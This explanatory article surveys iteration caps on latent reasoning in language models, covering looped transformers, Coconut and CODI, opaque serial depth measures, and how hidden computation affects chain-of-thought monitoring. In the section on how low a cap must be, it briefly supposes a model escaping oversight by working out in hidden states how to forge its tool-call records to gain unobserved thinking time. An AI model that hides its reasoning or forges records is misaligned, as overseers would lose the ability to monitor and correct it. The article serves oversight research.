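# Iteration caps on latent reasoning as a limit on illegible computation in language models

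## What an iteration cap limits

An iteration cap is an upper limit on the number of hidden computing steps that a language model may take before it has to write the next piece of text. It applies to models that do some of their reasoning in long lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. Ordinary language models reason at length only by writing, and safety researchers have come to rely on this because a person or a second program can read the reasoning and flag any plan to cheat or sabotage. Hidden steps could make the writing unnecessary. A cap is appealing because a developer could in principle raise it to improve performance or lower it to improve oversight. Whether it works that way depends on exactly what the cap counts.

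### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each position's vector, and the feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The vector that leaves a layer is called a hidden state.

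At the top of the stack the model has to get back to words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this last step as

p(next token) = softmax(W·h)

where h is the final hidden state at the latest position, W is a matrix that gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, and softmax is a function that turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds it in at the bottom of the stack. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass, and in an ordinary transformer it yields one token. The software also stores some intermediate results from each position, the keys and values that later positions look up through attention. Engineers call this store the KV cache.

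A forward pass contains an enormous amount of arithmetic, but most of it runs in parallel, and only a small number of operations have to run in sequence. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts these sequential operations for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers. Each layer has five, three for attention and two for the feed-forward step, so a forward pass has 470. Making the layers wider adds parallel work but does not change the total.

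### Why an ordinary transformer has to write

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Information moves up a column through the layers, and attention carries it rightward to later columns, but nothing inside the network carries it down. If the model works out an intermediate result in layer 90, later tokens can use that result only in layer 91 and above. The result can get back to the lower layers only through the emitted token, which enters the next forward pass as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer must pass through written text.

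Suppose a problem needs 1,000 steps, each step depends on the result of the one before, and a layer can do one step. A model with 94 layers can do 94 steps before it has to write something down in its chain of thought, which is its working memory.

This memory holds far less than the network's hidden state. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers holds 40,960, roughly 2,700 times as much. Much of what the network has computed by its top layer therefore never reaches the first layer of the next pass. This is the main engineering reason to look for another way to carry information between passes, although raw capacity overstates the loss by an unknown amount, because nobody knows how many of the 40,960 bits are useful.

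Korbak and colleagues argue from the bottleneck that, for hard enough tasks, a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The first part follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training, because a model that has learned to predict human text tends to use words roughly as people use them. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, or write harmless-looking reasoning while keeping the incriminating part in its hidden states. They also leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning at all. Because an iteration cap constrains the architecture, it can directly preserve the first part of the property, but it preserves the second only if training keeps the chain of thought understandable.

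### Two ways round the bottleneck

Engineers have built two main kinds of model that can reason longer without writing. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it emits a token:

text token → first layers → block → block → block → last layers → text token

The "block" is a set of layers that runs repeatedly with the same weights, and the output of each loop feeds into the next. Huginn, the looped model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has two opening layers, a block of four, and two closing layers. With 32 loops, these eight layers act like a stack of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

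Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, leaves the stack as it is and changes what goes in at the bottom. Where an ordinary model would convert its final hidden state into a token and feed in that token's embedding, Coconut feeds in the hidden state itself, which its designers call a continuous thought:

question in text → all layers → hidden state → all layers → hidden state → all layers → text token

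This adds a second downward path to the grid. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the same grid to define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable step.

A latent step is one pass whose result returns to the network as a vector instead of text, and the iteration cap is the largest number of such steps allowed between one text token and the next. How much computation a cap allows depends on the size of each step, which varies widely. Twenty loops of Huginn's block amount to 80 layers, while twenty Coconut-style passes through a network as deep as Qwen3-235B would amount to 1,880.

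The limit can also be expressed in serial operations. The essay on neuralese adapts a definition from Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic. Under his definition, a system still has a text bottleneck if no path of more than 100,000 heavy serial operations (matrix multiplications, for example) avoids a human-understandable format such as tokens. The essay lowers this threshold to 10,000. At 470 operations per pass, a network like Qwen3-235B could make about 212 passes in a row without text under Roger's threshold and about 21 under the essay's. An ordinary transformer makes only one, so a system could meet either definition and still do many times more hidden work.

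### Three numbers that share a name

People who speak of a cap on latent steps may have any of three numbers in mind.

One is the training count, the number of latent reasoning steps the model took during training. It can be fixed or varied. Geiping and colleagues drew Huginn's loop count at random for each training step, with a mean of 32 and a long tail of much higher values, so that the model would work with different counts later.

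The run count is the number of steps the model takes when somebody uses it, and the training count does not determine it. Hao and colleagues ran the same Coconut model with anything from zero to six continuous thoughts by moving the marker that ends the hidden phase. They also considered training a small classifier so that the model could end the phase itself. With such a stopping rule, the run count varies from one question to the next, and only an upper limit on it is a cap. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider the largest depth in actual use the most important figure to track. They would also like to know the largest depth at which the model still runs feasibly and performs well, which can be higher.

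The last is the promised maximum, a developer's public commitment not to exceed some number of iterations. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends something similar. It asks AI companies to publish a policy on architectures that allow much more hidden reasoning, and information that helps outsiders judge whether the company follows it.

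These numbers can differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, a company might train a looped model at an average of 32 loops, run it at 8 and promise never to go above 16. Tests at 8 loops are evidence about the deployed product, but much weaker evidence about the same weights at 32 loops. An employee could raise the count to 32 by changing a setting, and so could a thief who had copied the weights and wasn't bound by the promise. The promise restricts what the developer does without changing what the network can do. The training count does affect what the network can do, but it isn't a strict limit, because a model trained with varying counts may still work at counts somewhat above the usual ones.

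### Legible, faithful, monitorable

A cap is meant to keep reasoning in text that is useful to an overseer. Usefulness depends on several properties, including legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the text, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains. A clear paragraph that leaves out the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-run test in which another language model scores the two properties separately.

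Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, count a written step as faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produces the output. Monitorability is how well someone who sees the model's writing and actions can predict properties of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores this as the share of bad cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases that it lets through. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it lets no good cases through.

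These are different qualities, and Li and colleagues looked at two cases in which one was present without another. In the first, DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security holes. The researchers blocked a direction in the model's activations that was associated with the written step "this code has a vulnerability". The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they blocked random directions, which is statistically borderline evidence of a causal link between the written step and the answer. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer. The jury's grades matched the human labels 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

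One of the jury's mistakes shows that legibility doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. The jury accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that null characters inside a string would make a length function return too small a number, so that the copying functions would overflow the buffer. The explanation is readable but wrong, because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the length function.

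In the other case, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, while seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Li and colleagues point out that a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the written reasoning helped. The samples are small and the models are modest by current standards. The modest result that matters for a cap is that success on one of these properties does not substitute for measuring another.

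### Is a loop safer than a continuous thought?

An informal note from 2025 compared the safety of Coconut and Huginn-style looping. Coconut seemed more alarming because it replaces stretches of readable reasoning with vectors. Translating each vector into its nearest token would lose information, since the method is meant to pass along more than a token can hold. Looping seemed less alarming. It lengthens the computation between two readable tokens, and in that respect a looped model appeared no more dangerous than an ordinary model of equal depth.

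The note then gives a reason to doubt its own intuition. A run of continuous thoughts is roughly the same as looping for a very long time on a single token, so it is unclear why one should seem so much scarier than the other.

The doubt is justified as far as depth is concerned. Sheffield and colleagues calculate depth in a similar way for both designs, multiplying the depth of a pass by the number of latent steps for Coconut, and the depth of an iteration by the number of loops for a looped transformer. They note that a 60-layer stack run twice can have about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model. But designers use the steps differently. A looped model still emits a text token after each set of loops, so a written chain of thought can continue alongside the hidden computation. Coconut's hidden steps replace the written sentences.

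Comparing a looped model to an ordinary model of equal depth is also reassuring only if such an ordinary model exists. Researchers have experience with ordinary transformers of around a hundred layers, but not with ones of 5,000 layers, a depth that a looped model could reach by running more iterations. Sheffield and colleagues think that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth among ordinary models. So the comparison supports only a low cap.

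### Three claims about the cap

The hope that a cap can work as a safety dial contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first is that a cap on latent steps between tokens sets a known maximum length for any unreadable chain of computation. This follows almost directly from the definition of a cap, provided that the count includes every route by which vectors can travel from one part of the text to another.

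The second claim, that a cap bounds hidden capability (what the model can do without writing anything down), does not follow from the first. Some researchers have trained models to fold several written reasoning steps into a single forward pass, which adds no depth by Sheffield and colleagues' measure. A better model may also achieve more in the same number of steps. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accordingly calls for methods to test what dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought, in addition to work on keeping that chain monitorable.

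The third claim is that a cap keeps written reasoning informative, so that an overseer who reads it learns what the model is doing. The cap has the least direct effect here. Training that rewards only correct answers can push a chain of thought away from ordinary language even if the architecture stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count such garbled text as a readable step because they want a measure that a company can apply before training begins. A model could therefore stay well under its cap and need written reasoning for every hard problem, but still write that reasoning in a form that no one can use.

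## Opaque serial depth: measuring how much computation a cap permits

Latent steps vary so much in size that comparing two caps requires a common unit. Layers are hard to use as this unit because it isn't clear what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a plain matrix multiplication. They avoid these questions by taking a unit from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or parallel hardware a problem requires.

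### Circuit depth

A circuit here is a diagram that breaks a calculation into very small operations, called gates. Wires carry numbers into each gate and carry its result to later gates or to an output, never back to an earlier gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger, for example) and gates that apply a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth is roughly the time the calculation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

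Most functions have many circuits, some deeper than others. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, takes three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define a network's depth by the shallowest circuit that does the same job:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits that compute f and have size polynomial in S, of the circuit's longest path

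Here f is the function the network computes, and S is the number of parameters, the values that training sets. Taking the minimum makes the result independent of how an engineer wrote the code.

The limit on circuit size prevents anyone from replacing a deep calculation with a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input. Looking up an answer takes a depth of only about n for n inputs, but the table needs around 2ⁿ entries. For 300 yes-or-no inputs, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it would be unreasonable to conclude that a model does no sophisticated serial reasoning just because someone could in principle store all its answers. The limit makes little difference for current transformers, because a lookup circuit would be far deeper than the network itself. Its depth would be about the number of inputs, which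 is the context length times the embedding width, or about 688 million for a model like Gemma 3 27B. The limit starts to matter for designs that take so many hidden steps that their depth exceeds the number of inputs.

### From depth to opaque depth

By this definition alone, an ordinary model that writes a long chain of thought would look extremely deep, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points in the computation as interpretable. The input and output text always count as interpretable, and the chain-of-thought tokens normally do too. From each marked point, they trace the computation back until every route reaches another marked point, then measure the depth of that stretch. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth they find. A transformer that writes 10,000 tokens therefore has the opaque depth of one forward pass,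 since each token ends one stretch and starts the next.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but the depth of any correct circuit is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network's own code already describes one such circuit. The algorithm computes that circuit's depth by working back from an interpretable point, adding the depth of each operation to that of the deepest branch leading into it. Gates take at most two numbers, so a sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n levels of pairwise addition, rounded up.

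Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Operations along the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
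| Whole network | | 9 |

The four neurons in a layer compute in parallel, so having four instead of one increases the depth only by the two levels of addition that combine their results.

The same method, applied by hand to Google's open Gemma 3 models, gives these upper bounds, where T is the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Layers | Depth formula | Bound at maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
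| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context adds even less, raising the 27B model's bound by 20, because only ten of its 62 layers attend to the whole context.

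Depth figures such as 11,662 are useful for comparing designs, provided the same method produced them, but they don't count reasoning steps. In a typical layer of the 1B model, for example, four normalisation steps that only rescale vectors account for 68 of the layer's depth of 169. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also published a program that calculates bounds automatically. It takes a few seconds, whereas a hand calculation can take hours, but its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. For the 27B model it gives 14,856.

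### How the architecture changes the result

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how depth grows as models get larger. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the width of the hidden state, T the number of tokens and K the number of continuous thoughts. The notation O(…) means "grows no faster than this, apart from a constant factor".

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
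| Ordinary transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous latent reasoning | O(LK(log T + log D)) |
| Hidden memory that persists between queries | no bound in terms of L, T and D |

In an ordinary transformer, a hidden chain of computation can pass through each layer once. Attention sums over T tokens, but it adds them in pairs, so the depth of the sum grows only with log T. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain can gain a step at every token. The difference is large at 128,000 tokens, where log₂ T is about 17.

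Each continuous thought adds a pass through all L layers, so depth rises in proportion to K, the number that an iteration cap limits. The cap cannot bound depth when a model has a persistent hidden memory, because the model can read a stored vector, process it further and write it back. Each use lengthens the chain, even if it stays under the cap. Full-bandwidth transformers, which carry a hidden vector alongside each text token, raise a similar problem within one piece of text.

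The result for recurrent networks is a worst case. Redwood Research points out that some designs that normally run token by token, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, can also be computed in parallel with only modest extra depth. Because the definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit, these designs count as moderately deeper than transformers even when the software runs them recurrently. Kimi-K3, a recent open model with DeltaNet-style layers, is in this group.

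### Which steps count as readable

The calculated depth can depend mainly on which points are treated as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measures DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over a series of steps. If the information passed between steps is treated as opaque, the automatic calculator gives a depth of 608,016 for 48 steps, 28.6 times the 21,235 of the comparable Gemma 4 model. Treating that information as interpretable reduces the depth to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

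Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. An evaluator can test whether people, or language models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of the point, or can look at what training optimised the point to do. Training to imitate human writing counts in its favour, while heavy training on other goals counts against it. They acknowledge that both methods require judgement.

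Redwood Research wanted a rule that a company could apply before training a model, and it turned the second approach into one. Its measure, NLS depth, treats a point as interpretable only if the text there is "natural-language-rooted", which has four conditions:

- The model learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and structured data qualify, as do chains of thought from other models that meet the standard.
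- Virtually every token comes from that original training or has a meaning that somebody assigned to it individually, like a marker for the end of a text. Continuous thoughts, invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't qualify.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training doesn't send gradients back through the tokens. Gradients are the signals that determine how each weight changes, and letting them through would tune the intermediate states for usefulness in small increments, with no regard to what the words mean.

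The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to translate hidden states into long blocks of text and another to translate the text back. Every step would then pass through English words, but if the translation preserved nearly everything, the system would work just like one that passed the hidden states directly, and the English might have little connection to its apparent meaning. NLS depth counts such a system as deep.

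A model can feed back a blended token, which is a weighted mixture of several possible next words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call blended tokens interpretable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood Research would not, because the model received no such mixtures in pre-training. A long chain of thought made of blended tokens therefore has the opaque serial depth of one forward pass by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard, but of hundreds by Redwood Research's.

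Sheffield and colleagues also consider replacing the conditions with a limit on how much information each step may emit. Nobody would then have to judge how a developer trained the model. The rule would class Coconut and language diffusion as deep, but it would accept a model that reasons in a private vocabulary of invented tokens, which could be hard to monitor.

### The same model with a smaller number

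NLS depth also redefines a gate, which may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and limits the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. Redwood Research prefers a fixed limit because a polynomial limit is meaningful only for a family of larger and larger networks, whereas a company needs to measure one particular network.

More powerful gates make for shallower circuits. Redwood Research packs pairs of 16-bit numbers into single values, merges neighbouring operations into one gate and computes normalisation factors alongside other work. Its bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490. For a standard transformer it offers an approximation:

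NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean "round up". For the 1B model, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, within about 1% of the detailed calculation. For the 27B model, it gives 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues report 11,662.

Two companies could therefore report depths that differ by a factor of two for identical networks. Redwood Research suggests that a company that keeps its architecture secret should state its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

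### Looping Gemma 3 27B

A worked example using Gemma 3 27B shows what different caps would permit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that the model's 62 layers contribute 11,610 to its opaque serial depth and the remaining operations (looking up the input embedding, a final normalisation and scoring the vocabulary) contribute 52. The example is hypothetical, since Gemma 3 wasn't trained to loop and would probably produce nonsense if forced to.

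If the whole stack runs k times before each token, the layers count k times and the remaining operations count once:

depth = 11,610 × k + 52

Six continuous thoughts require seven passes. The first six each produce a vector, and the seventh turns the last vector into text. The seventh pass is also part of the hidden chain because no readable text comes between it and the first six. Ignoring the few operations that normalise the vectors between passes, the depth is 11,610 × 7 + 52.

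| Configuration | Passes without text | Circuit depth, upper bound | Multiple of the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 11,662 | 1.0 |
| 2 loops | 2 | 23,272 | 2.0 |
| 4 loops | 4 | 46,492 | 4.0 |
| 6 continuous thoughts | 7 | 81,322 | 7.0 |
| 32 loops | 32 | 371,572 | 31.9 |

Six continuous thoughts have exactly the same opaque serial depth as seven loops. This is consistent with the suspicion that Coconut and looping on a single token are roughly equivalent in depth.

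It also shows a problem with Redwood Research's shorthand, which multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of latent steps. For six thoughts, this gives 69,972, which leaves out the pass that writes the answer. The omission is negligible with a thousand thoughts, but with a cap of one thought, the shorthand would give the model the same depth as an ordinary transformer, even though its hidden chain is twice as long.

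The depth of open models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (the ones used for each token). Redwood Research combines this with a fivefold yearly growth in training compute and estimates that ordinary transformers get about 1.22 times deeper each year. At that rate, they would take about 17 years to become 32 times deeper. A developer with a working looped model could get the same increase by raising the loop count, if the model still performed well at the higher count.

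### Fabien Roger's threshold

None of these configurations would exceed Roger's threshold of 100,000 serial operations between pieces of readable text. The figure of 371,572 can't be compared directly with that threshold because Roger counts in different units. *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* counts two heavy operations for each attention block and two for each feed-forward block, which comes to about 400 for a pass through GPT-3. By the same rule, Gemma 3 27B has 62 × 4 = 248 heavy operations per pass, so six continuous thoughts take 1,736 and 32 loops take 7,936.

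For Gemma 3 27B, each heavy operation corresponds to about 47 levels of circuit depth. Roger's threshold of 100,000 heavy operations would therefore allow 403 consecutive passes of the model, or a circuit depth of around 4.7 million. Anyone who compared circuit depth with his 100,000 without converting it first would reject a looped model at nine loops.

The threshold would also make a poor safety limit, though Roger never claimed it was one. He wrote it to settle a forecasting question about whether the first AI systems to dramatically speed up AI research would think mainly in text. For reference, he notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a human brain can perform 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. A person can think of something worth hiding in that time, although nobody knows whether a neuron firing is comparable to a matrix multiplication.

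### How low is low enough?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks limits on depth are much less reassuring than they sound. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quotes a post in which he imagines a company defending its looped model on the grounds that it still emits a token every so often, with only a low-depth circuit in between. Irving calls this a bad argument and describes a depth in the hundreds as "a fake bound". He had put the idea to specialists in circuit complexity, and their shared view so far was that a depth bound is of significant use only if it is "very low".

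The essay interprets Irving's "hundreds" as hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than a hundred serial operations per token. On that reading, Gemma 3 27B would pass a hundred layers at two loops and reach 248 at four, and some ordinary transformers are already close to the range Irving dismisses.

The theory behind the measure gives him some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are beyond circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. One such problem is planning a series of actions when their outcomes are partly random. An overseer would want this kind of protection, but the result concerns what happens as problems grow without limit. It doesn't identify any problem of a given size that a particular network can't solve.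 The base-2 logarithm of Gemma 3 27B's full input size is about 29, and the bound on its depth is 11,662, roughly 400 times as much, so the model might still be able to do a great deal of planning within that bound.

How low a bound has to be also depends on how much hidden reasoning a model would need to do harm. The essay argues that this may be less than researchers used to assume. A model trying to escape oversight might only have to work out in hidden states how to forge the records of its tool calls (its requests to other software), rather than its whole plan. It could then use the forged calls to gain more time to think unobserved.

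Irving's objection is strong against inferring safety from a depth figure alone. It is weaker against using depth to compare designs, because a model with twice the depth of its predecessors is still closer to systems researchers have tested than one with thirty times their depth.

### What the count leaves out

Depth depends only weakly on width. If each hidden layer of the small network above had 4,096 neurons instead of four, the number of weights between the two layers would rise from 16 to nearly 17 million, while the depth would rise from 9 to 29. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report a similar contrast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. It has 91 billion parameters and a calculated depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They infer that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but these two models also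 differ in their number of layers (28 versus Gemma's 48) and in the context length used for the calculation (512 tokens versus 128,000).

Ignoring width is reasonable for most safety purposes, since parallel work can't replace a long sequence of dependent steps. Redwood Research worries about one exception, a large group of models that send each other vectors. Such a group may have little more depth than a single recurrent model running for the same time, but it could do far more hidden work and coordinate while doing it. Redwood Research therefore also proposes measuring the total arithmetic performed by any set of models that communicate without readable text.

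Garbled text, which NLS depth counts as readable, is a harder problem. Adding a requirement that the chain of thought stay legible could backfire by giving companies a reason to train their models to write clean English, which might produce tidy reasoning that conceals more. A separate check is to reword the chain of thought without changing its meaning and see whether the model still performs as well. If it does worse, it may have been relying on something other than the meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing alone can also hurt performance.

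Even readable text may explain little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. Both drafts count as interpretable, but an overseer can see only that the answer changed, not why.

The count can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, runs two long normalisation routines in every layer, and each adds 100 to the NLS depth. The total of 12,200 is more than twice the approximate figure for the whole of Gemma 3 27B. Yet each routine handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't carry out any dangerous reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition and would let companies argue for leaving such operations out. It expects clear cases like this one to be more common than ambiguous ones, because developers have less reason to avoid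 long loops that take little compute, but it concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. A better measure might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it, but nobody has yet worked out how to do that.

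## Coconut: a fixed number of continuous thoughts

Much of the research on continuous thoughts builds on Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, introduced in December 2024 to make reasoning more efficient. Most words in a written solution only keep the sentences fluent, while a few require careful planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on each. Coconut lets the model do the intermediate work in vectors and return to words for the answer. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, so they are more useful for understanding the method than for predicting what it would do in a large modern model.

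### Replacing written steps with hidden ones

A model that has only received word embeddings as inputs can't immediately use its own final hidden states instead, so Hao and colleagues teach it in stages. The first stage is ordinary training on written solutions. At stage k, they replace the first k written steps of each solution with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is the number of thoughts that replace one written step.

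One example comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. John has his grass cut back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month and each cut costs $100, so what does he pay in a year? The written solution has four steps. With c = 2, the model would train on it like this:

| Stage | Hidden part | Written part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer |
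| 1 | 2 thoughts | 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts | 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts | 100 × 3 = 300; answer |
| Final | 6 thoughts | answer |

Hao and colleagues stopped adding continuous thoughts after the third training stage, and the final stage removed any written reasoning steps that remained. A problem that needs eight written steps therefore gets the same six continuous thoughts as one that needs two.

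The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to resemble the sentence it replaced. Training with n thoughts takes n + 1 passes, one after another, which makes poor use of hardware designed for parallel work.

Hao and colleagues used a constant number of thoughts at run time because it was simpler than a trained stopping rule and worked about as well. They did not choose Coconut's six steps to limit the model's illegible computation.

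### What the thoughts added

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K and two logic tasks with invented vocabulary. In ProntoQA, the model is given a list of facts such as "each yumpus is a lorpus" and must decide whether a statement about some individual is true. In ProsQA, which they created, the model must decide which of two categories an individual belongs to. ProsQA problems have more dead ends, and on average contain 23 names and categories with 36 links between them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with c = 2 on GSM8K and c = 1 on the logic tasks.

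| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut, six thoughts | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's curriculum with no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's curriculum with blank tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Six thoughts without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, Coconut closes two-thirds of the accuracy gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing, and it takes 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, it beats written reasoning by almost 20 percentage points.

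The lower rows show how much of this is due to the hidden steps. On GSM8K, the curriculum alone raises the score from 16.5% to 21.6%. Blank tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in but feed nothing back from the top layer, raise it to 24.1%. Returning the hidden state to the bottom of the network, which multiplies depth, adds the last 10 points. On ProsQA, however, the curriculum without any thoughts scores within 1.5 points of Coconut. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not limit performance on the logic tasks.

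They also varied c on GSM8K. Accuracy rose steadily as c went from 0 to 1 to 2 (zero, three and six thoughts). With c = 3 (nine thoughts), it fell slightly and became less consistent. In the training logs, errors jumped sharply when three thoughts were added at once, so the fall probably reflects unstable training and isn't evidence that nine thoughts are too many. Each value of c required a newly trained model, so the comparison shows what a developer might gain by training with more thoughts, but not what happens when somebody lowers the number on a finished model.

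The gains were smaller on larger models. With c = 1, Coconut raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.2-3B from 26.0% without reasoning to 31.7%, and that of Llama 3-8B from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that extensive training on text makes it harder for a model to switch to vectors.

### CODI, and a fairer comparison

CODI, a 2025 method, teaches the same skill by training one model to reason in writing and another to reason in continuous thoughts. Training pulls the second model's hidden state at a key token towards the first's. A small additional network adjusts each vector before it goes back into the model as input. CODI also normally uses six continuous thoughts.

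*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compares the two methods on a version of GSM8K. On GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2%, Coconut 33.1% and written reasoning 41.6%. On Llama 3.2 1B, the corresponding scores were 56.0%, 35.7% and 59.4%. Hidden steps can therefore nearly match written ones on easy arithmetic, at least in small models with a good training method.

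These scores come from models that differ in their training as well as in how they reason. To separate the two, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or use continuous thoughts. Coconut's advantage on ProsQA disappeared, with the GPT-2 version scoring 94.2% whether or not it used continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, the thoughts did not help Coconut (22.1%, versus 22.4% for answering immediately) but helped CODI on GPT-2 (33.7% versus 27.8%). They lowered the score of CODI on Llama by 2.4 points, although an earlier experiment by other researchers had found a gain of 4.9 points.

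I would trust this control less for arithmetic than for logic.

Joint training lowered Coconut's arithmetic score from 33.1% to 22.1%, so it may have kept the model from learning to use its continuous thoughts.

### When the answer settles

Capping a model at two thoughts doesn't change its answer if it has already reached that answer by then. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how early this happens by cutting the latent reasoning short and comparing the result with the answer after all six thoughts. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts. On arithmetic with GPT-2, Coconut reached its final answer after 69% of its budget on average, or about four thoughts, and CODI after 54%. With Llama, Coconut needed 23% and CODI 38%. Models that reasoned in writing needed 99% of their written steps with GPT-2 and 91% with Llama.

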